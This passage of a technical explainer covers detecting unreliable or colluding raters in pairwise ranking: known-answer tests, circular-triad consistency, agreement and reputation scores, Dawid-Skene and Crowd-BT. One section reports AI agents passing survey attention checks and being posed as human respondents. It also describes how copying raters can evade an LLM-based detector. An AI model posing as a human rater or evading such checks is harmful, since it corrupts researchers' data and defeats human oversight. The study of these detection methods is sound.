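The first factor grows as tests replace real questions, and the second shrinks as the organiser learns the biases better. Their product is smallest when k is close to $\sqrt{\ell}$, which gives about 10 tests in 100 answers and 20 in 400, so the share of tests should fall as raters do more work. If raters differ in precision as well as bias, the best number of tests is up to about 1.7 times as large.

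An organiser needs fewer tests if he uses all the answers to estimate the raters' biases and the unknown quantities together. If there are as many raters as items and each rater gives $\ell$ answers, the best number of tests per rater is about $\ell$ divided by the square root of the number of items. With 400 items and 100 answers per rater, that is 5 tests. Ranking methods can also start from as few as five pairs with known answers. But the reduction depends on modelling the raters correctly. When Liu and colleagues simulated biased raters and analysed the answers with a model that ignored bias, the joint method needed almost half of all answers to be tests, and it still did worse than scoring raters on the tests alone.

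Their real data show why having no tests at all is risky. They asked 155 students to estimate the prices of 80 household items, and the students as a group guessed too low. Comparing raters with each other can't reveal an error they share.

These formulas are for organisers who want to adjust raters' answers, which requires less evidence than excluding a rater. Ten tests may be enough for a rough correction, but as the table shows, they are weak evidence for exclusion.

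### How tests go wrong

Tests on obvious pairs measure mostly attention, which helps in catching raters who answer at random. If competent raters get 95% of easy tests right, requiring eight correct answers out of ten removes about 1% of them and 95% of the random raters. But a careful rater who is bad at judging close pairs also passes, so his score doesn't show how reliable he is on the comparisons that decide the ranking. An organiser who wants to measure both attention and skill at close pairs can mix easy and hard tests and score them separately.

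Raters can also find out which comparisons are tests. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that colluding workers can exploit the limited size of a test set. A high score may then mean only that a rater belongs to the colluding group. Organisers can make this harder by using a large pool of test comparisons and continually replacing them, or avoid it by judging a random sample of answers afterwards.

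Some raters work carefully only while they think someone is checking, which an entrance test alone can't detect. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues studied online workers drawing boxes around faces in photographs (*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, 2021). They first tried five common quality measures, including bonuses and splitting up the task. Only visible tests, in which workers learn how they did, improved the work. Testing both at the start and throughout kept quality up better than either alone, and their best design raised accuracy by 7.5%. Visible tests train honest raters, but they also show dishonest ones what a test looks like.

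A saboteur who lies about only one item is much harder to catch. With 50 items there are 1,225 pairs, and his item appears in 49 of them, or 4%. If the organiser draws ten test pairs at random, there is a 66% chance that none includes that item. Even if one does, the saboteur loses only one point. If a rater has an obvious favourite, the organiser should test him on pairs that include it.

Mistakes in the organiser's answer key also cause competent raters to be removed. Suppose one of the ten answers is the wrong way round. A rater with a reliability of 0.8 then has a 77% chance of reaching the pass mark of seven, instead of 88%, so the number of competent raters removed rises from 109 to 204. A random rater's chance of passing doesn't change. Better raters are more likely to lose the point, and a perfect rater is certain to lose it.

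If the answer key reflects the organiser's preferences, the test selects raters who share them, and the final ranking will seem to confirm his taste. Appen advises accepting more than one answer to subjective questions, and it automatically pauses a job when too many raters miss and contest its test questions. In a pairwise comparison, accepting both answers would let every rater pass, so the organiser should drop any test pair that trusted judges order differently. Feedback can also spread a bias, because raters learn from the examples the organiser picked.

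### AI programs that pass the tests

Attention checks, which require little more than careful reading, no longer separate people from programs. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reported that an AI respondent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) found that even three small, freely available models passed the checks in their test survey in every run.

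Researchers disagree about how often paid raters are programs. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and flagged 11–16% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk as automated, but at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged answers looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported that the survey company Prolific had funded the study and built the detector, and that Westwood objected that outsiders could not check it. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests and found failure rates between 6% and 41% on seven platforms, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person. Both studies concern surveys, and the share of programs among paid raters could well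 be different.

Raters who consult a chatbot are a separate problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid crowds for written answers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written text, and the more experienced researchers had noticed it more often. They mostly recognised it by its style or by how quickly it arrived. Only speed can be checked when raters compare two items, because they click on one instead of writing an answer.

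If a true ranking exists, a program that orders 90% of pairs correctly is a good rater and should pass a known-answer test. Fifty accounts running the same model are still a problem, because they will make the same mistakes and the organiser will count them as fifty separate opinions. If the organiser wants to know what people prefer, a program's answers are useless however well it scores. Raising the pass mark won't help, because chatbots that the prevalence study ran for comparison beat humans on nearly all its quality measures. A stricter test would remove people first.

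*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring raters on what they add to a language model's answers. The organiser has a model answer the comparisons, then takes only those on which it chose, for example, the left-hand item. A rater's score is how often he agrees with another rater about the same comparison, minus how often their answers match across two different comparisons. A rater who copies the model answers "left" every time, so the two rates are about equal and he scores close to zero, as does one who guesses. Two raters who look at the items will agree more often about the same comparison than about different ones, so they score above zero.

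This works only if, after accounting for the model's answer, people's judgements have more in common than copied answers do. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on two datasets of subjective labels, provided the organiser used the same model as the cheats. Their method can expose raters who copy or guess some of their answers. But a rater who forms his own judgement and then blends it with the model's can evade it, and catching him may take many known answers.

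### Selecting good items when most raters are unreliable

Testing raters one by one requires many known answers. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) instead uses a small number of trusted ratings to choose between whole groups of raters. In its simplest model, n raters score n items between 0 and 1. At least a fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, meaning that their scores match the organiser's on average and their errors are independent. The rest may be the majority and may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how reliable raters behave. Each rater scores at most k items, chosen at random. The organiser scores $k_0$ items himself after the raters finish, and wants to find the top fraction $\beta$ of all the items.

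The algorithm has three stages:

1. It estimates which items each rater would put in the best $\beta$ if he had scored all of them. Two raters will rarely have scored the same item, so it fits one large table, with a row for each rater, and favours tables whose rows repeat a few patterns.
2. It checks every row against the organiser's own scores and keeps the $\alpha n$ rows that choose the items he rated highest.
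3. It averages these rows and rounds the result to a definite set of items.

The reliable raters roughly agree, so their rows form a large group. At most $1/\alpha$ separate groups can be that large, or three if 30% of the raters are reliable. Malicious raters can form the other groups, but the organiser's scores show which group to believe. The method can therefore get past the one-half limit. For example, if half of a crowd reports A B C D and the other half reports D C B A, a single trusted comparison of A with D shows which half is right.

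The first stage also limits every row to a share $\beta$ of the items. Otherwise a rater who gave half the items top marks would have more influence than an honest one who thought only a tenth deserved them.

Steinhardt and colleagues proved that, with at least 99% probability, the chosen items are on average at most $\epsilon$ worse than the true best ones if k and $k_0$ are at least constant multiples of

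$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2}.$$

Neither number grows with n, so the organiser does no more work for a million items than for a thousand. A second theorem allows reliable raters to be harsher or more lenient than the organiser, as long as they see a clear difference wherever he sees a large one. It also covers cases with more items than raters, where each rater's workload grows in proportion to the ratio of items to raters. The organiser can get a rough ranking instead of a single set by repeating the selection for several values of $\beta$.

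The organiser's share of the work is realistic, but the raters' is not. Suppose 30% of raters are reliable and the organiser wants the better half of the items, with an average quality within 0.2 of the best possible. Ignoring constants, he must score about 175 items, and each rater must score about 46,000. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the raters' workload can probably be reduced, but that the organiser's is already close to the minimum.

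## Warning signs in the answers: self-contradiction and disagreement with others

An organiser who doesn't know any of the correct answers can still check whether a rater contradicts himself or disagrees with the others. Neither warning sign shows whether the rater is right, so both checks miss some bad raters and wrongly flag some good ones.

### Self-contradiction

The smallest possible contradiction is a circular triad (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X). Longer loops are possible too, but if a rater has compared every pair, each of them contains a circular triad, so counting triads is enough to find any contradiction. Suppose he has compared all pairs of n items, and item i has won $w_i$ of its comparisons. The number of circular triads is then

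$$T = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}.$$

The first term is the number of ways to choose three items. The second counts the consistent triples, because each has exactly one item that beats the other two.

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency,

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{max}},$$

where $T_{max}$ is the largest possible number of circular triads. It equals $(n^3-n)/24$ if n is odd and $(n^3-4n)/24$ if n is even. A rater who never contradicts himself scores 1, and one who does so as often as possible scores 0.

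Random answers have an average $\zeta$ above 0. There are eight ways to answer the three questions about a triple, and two of them are circular, so on average a quarter of a guesser's triples are circular. Seven items form 35 triples, so a guesser averages 8.75 circular ones. The maximum is 14, so the expected $\zeta$ is 0.375. With 30 items it is only 0.09. An organiser who compares raters on lists of different lengths should therefore use the share of circular triples instead of $\zeta$.

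Organisers of tastings and other sensory tests use the number of circular triads in a judge's answers to decide whether the judge is competent. For seven items, Iida (2009), *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, sets the limit at three, because a guesser produces three or fewer only about 3% of the time. Five items are too few for such a test, since a guesser has a 12% chance of avoiding every contradiction.

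The limit is strict for honest raters. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, consider a rater who has the same reliability p on every pair. Any three items then form a circular triad with probability p(1 − p), which gives these averages for seven items:

| Reliability | Circular triads out of 35 | $\zeta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 8.4 | 0.40 |
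| 0.7 or 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.78 |
| 1 or 0 | 0 | 1 |

A rater who is right 80% of the time averages 5.6 circular triads and would usually fail. Real raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs, which creates fewer circular triads. A rater with the same overall accuracy who follows the Bradley–Terry model averages 3.6 if the items are evenly spaced, which is still above the limit.

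A rater can fail because of a single mistake. If an otherwise perfect rater misclicks when comparing the best and worst of seven items, each of the five items between them forms a circular triad with those two, so he has five circular triads. If he instead reverses two neighbouring items, he has none, because his answers match a slightly different ranking.

The check also fails honest raters when the items are nearly equal, because even a careful rater who can't tell them apart is in effect guessing. Kendall and Babington Smith recognised this cause, and Iida lists two others from their paper: the quality being judged may not form a single scale, or several effects may be at work at once. If the items are at fault, many raters may contradict themselves in the same way. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), which asked people to pick the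 closer-looking of two coloured objects, notes that participants can agree strongly with each other even though each is inconsistent. An organiser who finds the same loop in many raters' answers should consider whether the question is at fault before blaming the raters.

The table also shows the check's main weakness, which is that it cannot distinguish a rater who is usually right from one who is usually wrong. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 produce the same score, and a rater who is always wrong scores a perfect 1. The check also misses a saboteur who promotes one item by placing it first in an otherwise honest order, because he does not contradict himself. The seven ballots are all full rankings, so everyone scores 1, including the two colluders.

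Checking for self-contradiction is therefore useful mainly against raters who click at random on pairs. It also detects raters who always click the left-hand item, provided the organiser shuffles which item appears on the left. If the items always appear in the same order, these raters' answers reproduce that order and contain no contradictions.

The choice of pairs also matters. If a rater judges 100 pairs drawn at random from 50 items, only about ten triples will have all three of their pairs among his answers. A guesser will make about 2.6 of them circular, compared with 1.7 for a rater with a reliability of 0.8, and that difference is too small to use. If the organiser instead gives him all 21 pairs of seven items, he gets 35 complete triples from about a fifth of the work. The organiser should also make the rater choose a side every time. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons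 method with and without ties* (2017) explains that ties create new kinds of contradiction, such as X equal to Y, Y equal to Z, but X better than Z, and that the standard formulas don't cover them.

### Language models that rank people

In June 2026, Pokharel and colleagues used $\zeta$ as a diagnostic for language models that rank people in need. Three small open models compared homeless households by vulnerability and emergency patients by urgency. With hundreds of cases in each dataset, the researchers had the models compare 40% of the pairs and estimated $\zeta$ from the complete triples. They also ran everything twice and compared the two final rankings using Kendall's tau. For 698 homeless families, the results were:

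| Model | $\zeta$ | Kendall's tau between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Qwen | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Random answers would give a $\zeta$ of nearly zero on a list this long, so none of the models was answering at random. Qwen's answers were the most self-contradictory, but its ranking was the most repeatable. This is possible because a model that makes the same contradictory choices each time will produce the same ranking.

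Pokharel and colleagues recommend starting with a small set of items, having the model compare every pair, and calculating $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ is high but the final rankings vary between runs, the organiser should collect more comparisons. If $\zeta$ is low, they argue, more data won't help. Their own simulations suggest that more data can help when the contradictions come from random error. With $\zeta$ fixed at 0.5, tau between two runs was about 0.55 for 20 items but 0.79 for 100, where each item takes part in many more comparisons.

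They also found that the share of circular triples stayed about the same as they included more items. This would happen with any judge, because they drew the smaller sets at random from the full one, so it isn't evidence, as they claimed, that the models' errors don't depend on how far apart two items are. The result does support starting with a small random sample. In simulations, $\zeta$ also predicted how accurate the final ranking was, but every simulated judge was honest.

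A judge with a low average rate of circular triples can still contradict itself often on particular sets of items. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested language models that judged texts for coherence, and on average fewer than 5% of triples were circular. But between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circular triple, and on one document 30.4% of Mistral-Small's triples were circular, which is worse than guessing. An organiser should therefore calculate the rate for each set of items as well as for each judge.

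### Agreement with other raters

Comparing raters with each other can expose a consistent liar. If raters err independently, a rater with reliability q gives the same answer as one with reliability p with probability

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p).$$

If the others have a reliability of 0.8, a rater who is equally good agrees with them 68% of the time, a guesser 50%, and a rater with a reliability of 0.2 only 32%. These differences shrink as the others become less reliable. If their reliability is 0.6, the same three raters agree with them 56%, 50% and 44% of the time. To separate the good rater from the guesser by two standard errors, the organiser needs about 30 comparisons in the first case and about 280 in the second. If the others' reliability is below 0.5, the order reverses and the good rater agrees with them least.

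The seven ballots show the effect of errors that are not independent. A rater's agreement score here is the share of pairs that he orders the same way as another rater, averaged over all other raters. The last two columns add a third and a fourth colluder who also report D C B A.

| Rater | Two colluders | Three colluders | Four colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 and r2, honest | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
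| r3, honest with one pair wrong | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| r4, honest with one pair wrong | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| r5, random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Each colluder | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

With two colluders the score works, though only narrowly for r5, who is 0.03 below an honest rater. Adding a third colluder raises the group's scores to match those of r1, r2 and r3, while the random rater moves above them. With four, the colluders have the highest scores and the two perfect raters have the lowest, even though the colluders are still a minority of the nine raters. This happens because each new colluder agrees completely with the rest of the group, which raises all their scores. An organiser who removed the raters with the lowest agreement would now remove the two perfect raters, which would help the colluders.

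Identical ballots can reveal collusion, but only on long lists. Four items have only 24 possible orders, so honest raters will often match, as r1 and r2 do. Two people who independently rank 20 items will almost never produce the same order. Low agreement with other raters, on its own, may only reflect unusual tastes.

Judges who contradict themselves often disagree with the others too. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) had several language models compare texts, and estimated the ranking and each model's reliability together. Models with higher estimated reliability tended to produce fewer circular triads. Neither measure would reveal a bias that all the models share.

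### Reputation scores

Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman's *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2017) presents two scores that penalise raters for disagreeing with others. It covers questions with two possible answers, a category that includes pairwise comparisons. Both scores ignore questions on which everyone agrees.

For each pair, the soft penalty divides one point equally among the raters who gave the same answer, so a rater on the smaller side gets a larger penalty. A rater's score is his average penalty. On the seven ballots, five raters prefer C to D and get a penalty of 1/5 each, while the two colluders prefer D to C and get 1/2 each. Over all six pairs, the honest raters average between 0.24 and 0.27, the random one 0.28 and the colluders 0.35. With a third colluder, this score fails too, because the colluders then average 0.26,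 exactly the same as r1, r2 and r3.

The hard penalty is designed for colluders who flood the questions with answers. On each disputed question, the algorithm picks one rater from each side and gives each a whole point. It picks them to spread the points as evenly as possible over all raters. A rater's score is his total number of points.

Suppose 20 honest raters, who are always correct, judge three pairs each, so that each of 30 pairs gets two honest answers. Three colluders then answer all 30 pairs wrongly. A majority vote gets every pair wrong, and the soft penalty is 1/2 for honest raters but only 1/3 for colluders. Under the hard penalty, the three colluders must share 30 points, or 10 each, while no honest rater can get more than three. The organiser can then get all 30 pairs right by settling each one in favour of whichever of its two penalised raters has the lower total.

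This works because the colluders answered far more questions than anyone else. On the seven ballots, everyone has judged every pair, so the hard penalty is useless. The algorithm assigns 12 points, and the most even division gives two points to five raters and one point to the other two, who can be the colluders.

Jagabathula and colleagues proved several guarantees:

- If nobody is malicious and the average reliability is above one half, more reliable raters get lower soft penalties on average. With five raters per pair and an average reliability of 0.8, the expected penalty is 0.33 for a rater with a reliability of 0.8 and 0.46 for a guesser.
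- If some raters give the same answer to every question, honest raters still get lower soft penalties as long as there are enough of them. With five answers per pair, shuffled sides and honest raters who are right 80% of the time, their formula allows up to about 25% of raters to click always on the left.
- If colluders know all the honest answers, k of them can sometimes make themselves indistinguishable from k honest raters, so some damage is unavoidable. When honest raters make no mistakes, the hard-penalty rule limits the number of wrong results to roughly a constant multiple of the unavoidable minimum.

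The guarantee that the soft penalty will clear reliable raters applies only to very large crowds. Suppose the cut-off is halfway between 0.33 and 0.46, and the chance of flagging a rater with a reliability of 0.8 must stay near 5%. The proof then requires about 240 answers from each rater, and with that many answers its bound is meaningless unless there are more than 1.4 million raters.

Raters who always click left are easier to catch by counting. Jagabathula and colleagues warn that removing everyone who always gives the same answer can remove nearly all the honest raters, if that answer is correct on all of their questions. Randomizing which item appears on the left largely removes this danger, because an honest rater then has about a one in 500 chance of choosing the same side ten times in a row, and about a one in 500,000 chance of choosing it 20 times in a row.

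The researchers also simulated crowds of 100 raters, about 30 of them malicious, and removed the ten with the highest penalties. The removals were correct 89–94% of the time when the malicious raters guessed, but only 70–77% of the time when they always gave the same answer. These figures are generous because removing an honest rater also counted as correct if he got fewer than 85% of his answers right. By that standard, about half of random removals would be correct. The hard penalty did better when the malicious raters answered many questions, and the soft penalty usually did better when they answered few.

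On five real datasets, removing up to ten raters improved the accuracy of six methods for combining answers by 9.8% on average. Much of this gain came from one method that assumes work is evenly distributed and had performed badly without filtering. Simple majority voting gained 2.9 percentage points on average with the hard penalty. In the dataset closest to ranking, 76 raters judged which of two events happened first. Majority voting was already right on 93.9% of the pairs, and removing five raters raised this to 94.4%.

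Even these gains are the best case, because Jagabathula and colleagues report them for whichever number of removals, from one to ten, gave the highest accuracy for each dataset and method. An organiser without known answers couldn't have identified that number. Across all the numbers they tried, filtering matched or improved accuracy in 66% of cases with the soft penalty and 70% with the hard one, and reduced it in the rest.

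## Estimating the ranking and each rater's reliability together

An organiser who knew the true ranking could measure each rater's reliability by counting the pairs the rater ordered correctly. If he instead knew the raters' reliability, he could weight their answers by it to get a better ranking. Usually he knows neither, but he can guess one, use it to estimate the other, and keep re-estimating each from the other until neither changes.

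With equal weights, the Kemeny ranking of the seven ballots is A C B D, which puts B and C in the wrong order. A rater who guesses would agree with any ranking on about three of the six pairs, so a simple weight for each rater is the number of pairs on which they agree with the current ranking, minus three.

| Rater | Agrees with A C B D | Weight | Agrees with A B C D | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
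| r1 and r2, honest | 5 of 6 | 2 | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| r3, honest with one pair wrong | 4 of 6 | 1 | 5 of 6 | 2 |
| r4, honest with one pair wrong | 6 of 6 | 3 | 5 of 6 | 2 |
| r5, random | 3 of 6 | 0 | 2 of 6 | −1 |
| r6 and r7, malicious | 1 of 6 | −2 | 0 of 6 | −3 |

In the first weighted vote, the three raters who prefer B to C have a total weight of 5. Those who prefer C have a total of −1, because the colluders' negative weights outweigh r4's vote. B therefore moves ahead of C, no other pair changes, and the result is the true order, A B C D. Recalculating the weights changes them slightly but not the order, so the procedure stops.

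Online rating systems can use the same kind of loop. Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic (2012), in *Rating through Voting*, begin by counting all votes equally. They then give each voter a trust score, which is higher for those who often chose what others chose, and count the votes again, weighting each by the voter's trust raised to a power. The loop converged after 10 to 40 rounds. Powers below 1.5 gave too little protection against unfair voters, while large ones sharply reduced the weight of many honest voters whose choices were less popular, so they chose 2. Like any score based on agreement, their trust score indicates reliability only if the crowd is mostly right.

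### Dawid and Skene's model

The standard statistical version comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes mistakes when recording facts about patients, even though nobody knows the true facts. Its model gives each observer a table of error rates, which lists the probability of each possible answer given each possible truth. It assumes that observers err independently once the truth is fixed.

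The fitting procedure, expectation–maximisation (EM), alternates two steps, which the crowdsourcing company Toloka describes in its software documentation. The first uses the current error rates to calculate how probable each possible truth is for each item. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. Suppose three raters compare A with B, and their current reliabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first prefers A and the other two prefer B. If neither order was more likely beforehand, the probability that A is better is

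$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.8.$$

The best rater outvotes the other two. When the second step updates the reliabilities, the best rater gets 0.8 of a correct answer for this pair and the other two get 0.2 each. Each round leaves the observed answers at least as probable under the model as they were before, which is why Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". It can still converge to a local optimum that is not the best solution overall.

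A full table of error rates can also describe a rater who always clicks left. He is always right when the left-hand item is better and always wrong otherwise, so his answer is equally probable in both cases and doesn't affect the result. A simpler version of the model gives each rater a single reliability for all questions.

The model's weakness for ranking is that it treats every pair as a separate question, so each pair needs several answers of its own, and the verdicts may form a loop (A above B, B above C, C above A). If every item has a score instead, an answer about A and B also helps to place A relative to C.

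### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined item scores with rater reliabilities. Their method, Crowd-BT, adds one parameter per rater to the Bradley–Terry model. This parameter, $\eta_k$, is the probability that rater k agrees with the true preference between two items. The probability that he puts i above j is then

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \eta_k\,\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} + (1-\eta_k)\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}.$$

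The two terms cover the cases where he prefers i and reports it, and where he prefers j and reports the opposite. His preference is uncertain when two items are close, so even a rater with $\eta = 1$ makes mistakes. If one item leads by 1, this rater orders the pair correctly 73% of the time, and a rater with $\eta = 0.8$ does so 64% of the time. As the lead grows, these figures approach 100% and 80%.

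A random rater has $\eta = 0.5$, so the formula gives 0.5 whatever the scores are, and his answers don't affect the estimated ranking. If a rater has $\eta = 0$, the method in effect reverses his answers and treats them like a perfect rater's, whether he is malicious or has merely misread the instructions and picks the easier text instead of the harder one.

Between these extremes, a rater's influence depends on $\eta$. When two items have equal scores, an answer pushes the scores apart in proportion to $2\eta - 1$, so a rater with $\eta = 0.75$ counts half as much as a perfect one. An imperfect rater's answers are discounted more when they are surprising. If a perfect rater prefers an item that is 4 points behind, his answer has nearly the largest effect possible. The same answer from a rater with $\eta = 0.9$ has only about an eighth of that effect, because he most likely made a mistake.

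Crowd-BT looks for the scores and reliabilities that make all the answers most probable, but there may be no such scores. If A and B have won every comparison with C and D, raising A and B and lowering C and D always improves the fit, so the scores drift apart forever. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary item with a fixed score $s_0$, which a perfect rater has compared with every real item, recording one win and one loss. The method then maximises

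$$\sum_k \sum_{(i,j)\in S_k} \log P_k(i \succ j) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \left[\log\frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0}+e^{s_i}} + \log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_0}+e^{s_i}}\right].$$

Here $S_k$ contains the pairs that rater k judged, each with the preferred item first, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the imaginary comparisons, which pull all scores gently towards $s_0$.

The fitting alternates between finding the best scores with the reliabilities held fixed and finding the best reliabilities with the scores held fixed. The result can depend on the starting point. By default, every rater starts with $\eta = 1$, so the first round is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. If the organiser suspects that most raters are bad, Chen and colleagues advise starting from each rater's accuracy on a few comparisons with known answers.

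They tested both starts on 100 simulated items and 100 simulated raters. They drew 400 pairs at random and had ten raters judge each one. The table gives the share of all item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Mean reliability of the raters | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, default start | Crowd-BT, start from five known answers per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
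| 0.833 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.667 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.500 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.333 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.166 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

When raters are right two thirds of the time on average, estimating their reliability raises accuracy by seven percentage points. The gain is smaller with better raters. When raters are right only a third of the time, starting the estimation from its default values produces a worse ranking than ignoring reliability, but five known answers per rater are enough to produce a good one.

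Accuracy also depends on how the organiser spreads the work. In another simulation with a mean reliability of 0.667, Chen and colleagues kept the total at 4,000 answers. Crowd-BT ordered about 80% of pairs correctly when 20 raters judged each of 200 pairs, 89% when ten judged each of 400, and 95% when one rater judged each of 4,000. Even when no pair was judged twice, the estimated reliabilities correlated at about 0.95 with the true ones, because the item scores connect answers about different pairs.

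The gain on real data was modest. 624 people on a crowdsourcing platform judged which of two passages was harder to read, making 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents whose school grade level was known. The plain Bradley–Terry model ordered 68.15% of pairs correctly, and Crowd-BT ordered 69.78% correctly. Most of these raters were good, and Crowd-BT estimated that about half were perfect. Each rater gave only about 20 answers, so the estimates of individual reliability are rough.

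Choosing the comparisons well reduced the number needed by much more. Chen and colleagues also built a version that picks the next pair and rater together, based on how much information the answer is expected to give about the scores and the rater. With extra weight on learning about raters, it needed 1,400 comparisons to reach 98% of the best accuracy, whereas random selection needed 7,250. With no weight on learning about raters, accuracy in simulations rose quickly and then fell, because the method kept assigning comparisons to bad raters.

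### Why the ranking can come out backwards

The failures in the table are close to the correct ranking in reverse. With a mean reliability of 0.333, the default start gets 10.9% of pairs right, so reversing its ranking would get 89.1% right.

This can happen because two opposite explanations fit the answers equally well. Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.8 says that A beats B. If we reverse the ranking and change his reliability to 0.2, his answer is as probable as before. In Crowd-BT's formula, replacing every $s_i$ with $-s_i$ swaps the two fractions, and replacing every $\eta_k$ with $1-\eta_k$ swaps them back. The imaginary item doesn't help, because it has one win and one loss against each real item and so favours neither ranking. More answers don't help either, because they also fit both explanations.

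The seven ballots have the same two solutions. If the procedure starts from D C B A, it gives the two perfect raters a weight of −3 and the colluders a weight of 3, and the ranking stays at D C B A. It reached the true order earlier only because the equal-weight ranking was already close to it. If two more colluders report D C B A, the equal-weight ranking of the nine ballots becomes C D B A, and one round of reweighting turns it into D C B A, the exact reverse of the true order. The colluders are still a minority, but together with the random rater and the occasional honest mistake, they make the starting ranking wrong enough that reweighting increases the error.

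The result at a mean reliability of 0.5 therefore depended partly on luck. The simulated reliabilities were symmetric around 0.5, so the default starting point was no more likely to lead to the true order than to its reverse.

Determining whether the ranking is the right way round or reversed requires information from outside the raters' answers, but very little. The organiser can run Crowd-BT from its default start and check the final ranking against a few comparisons with known answers. If the ranking is either 90% right or 90% wrong, the majority result from five randomly chosen known pairs will correctly show whether it is reversed 99% of the time. This check uses five known pairs in total, whereas testing 100 raters on five pairs each takes 500 answers. Testing each rater is still useful when the fit might get stuck at a poor solution that is not simply the reverse of a good one.

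Chen and colleagues suggest that an organiser without expert answers can treat the order of a pair as known if more than ten raters judged it and at least 90% agreed. This method can't show whether the estimated ranking is reversed, because if most raters lie in the same way, the pairs they agree on are the ones they got wrong.

A trusted rater can take the place of known answers. Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2011), studied how websites can identify abusive posts from users' up and down votes. Their method compares two posts at a time by measuring how often the same user gave both the same vote. A user who is right 80% of the time gives two good posts the same vote 68% of the time, because he is either right about both or wrong about both. The same is true of a user who is right only 20% of the time. Agreement therefore shows which posts belong together, but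 not which group is the good one.

The calculation puts these agreements in a table and finds the table's leading eigenvector. This is a list of numbers, one per post, whose products in pairs best reproduce the table. The sign of each post's number determines which of the two groups it belongs to. Changing every sign reproduces the table equally well, so the reversal problem occurs here too.

Ghosh and colleagues resolve this ambiguity with one user who is known to be right more than half the time. If his votes match the proposed grouping more often than not, the site keeps the grouping. Otherwise, it swaps the two groups. The site doesn't need to know exactly how reliable he is. If the grouping is nearly correct apart from a possible swap, 100 votes from a user who is right only 60% of the time will lead the site to the correct choice about 97% of the time.

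Once the direction is known, random raters do more harm than raters who are always wrong. The method's error bound is inversely proportional to the average of $(2p-1)^2$, where p is the probability that a rater answers correctly. If everyone is right 80% of the time, this average is 0.36. If a fifth of the raters guess at random instead, it falls to 0.29, but if that fifth always answer wrongly, it rises to 0.49, because the method can reverse their votes.

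Colluders who choose each vote freely are more dangerous. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the method tolerates a small share of them, but if honest users are right 80% of the time, their proof guarantees nothing once there are more than about six colluders per 100 honest users. The method also sorts posts into only two groups. An organiser could apply it to pairwise comparisons by treating "the left-hand item is better" as the claim to vote on, but the result would be a verdict on each pair instead of a ranking.

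### Other ways to model raters

Crowd-BT assumes that a fallible rater sometimes reports the opposite of the true preference, however obvious it is. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, assume instead that raters perceive items with different amounts of noise. Rater u sees item i's score as

$$z_i^u = s_i + \frac{\epsilon_i}{\gamma_u},$$

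where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $\gamma_u$ is his accuracy, and he ranks the items by what he sees. With a suitable noise distribution, the probability that he puts i above j is the Bradley–Terry probability with the score difference multiplied by $\gamma_u$. A $\gamma_u$ of zero describes a guesser and a negative one a rater who reverses the order.

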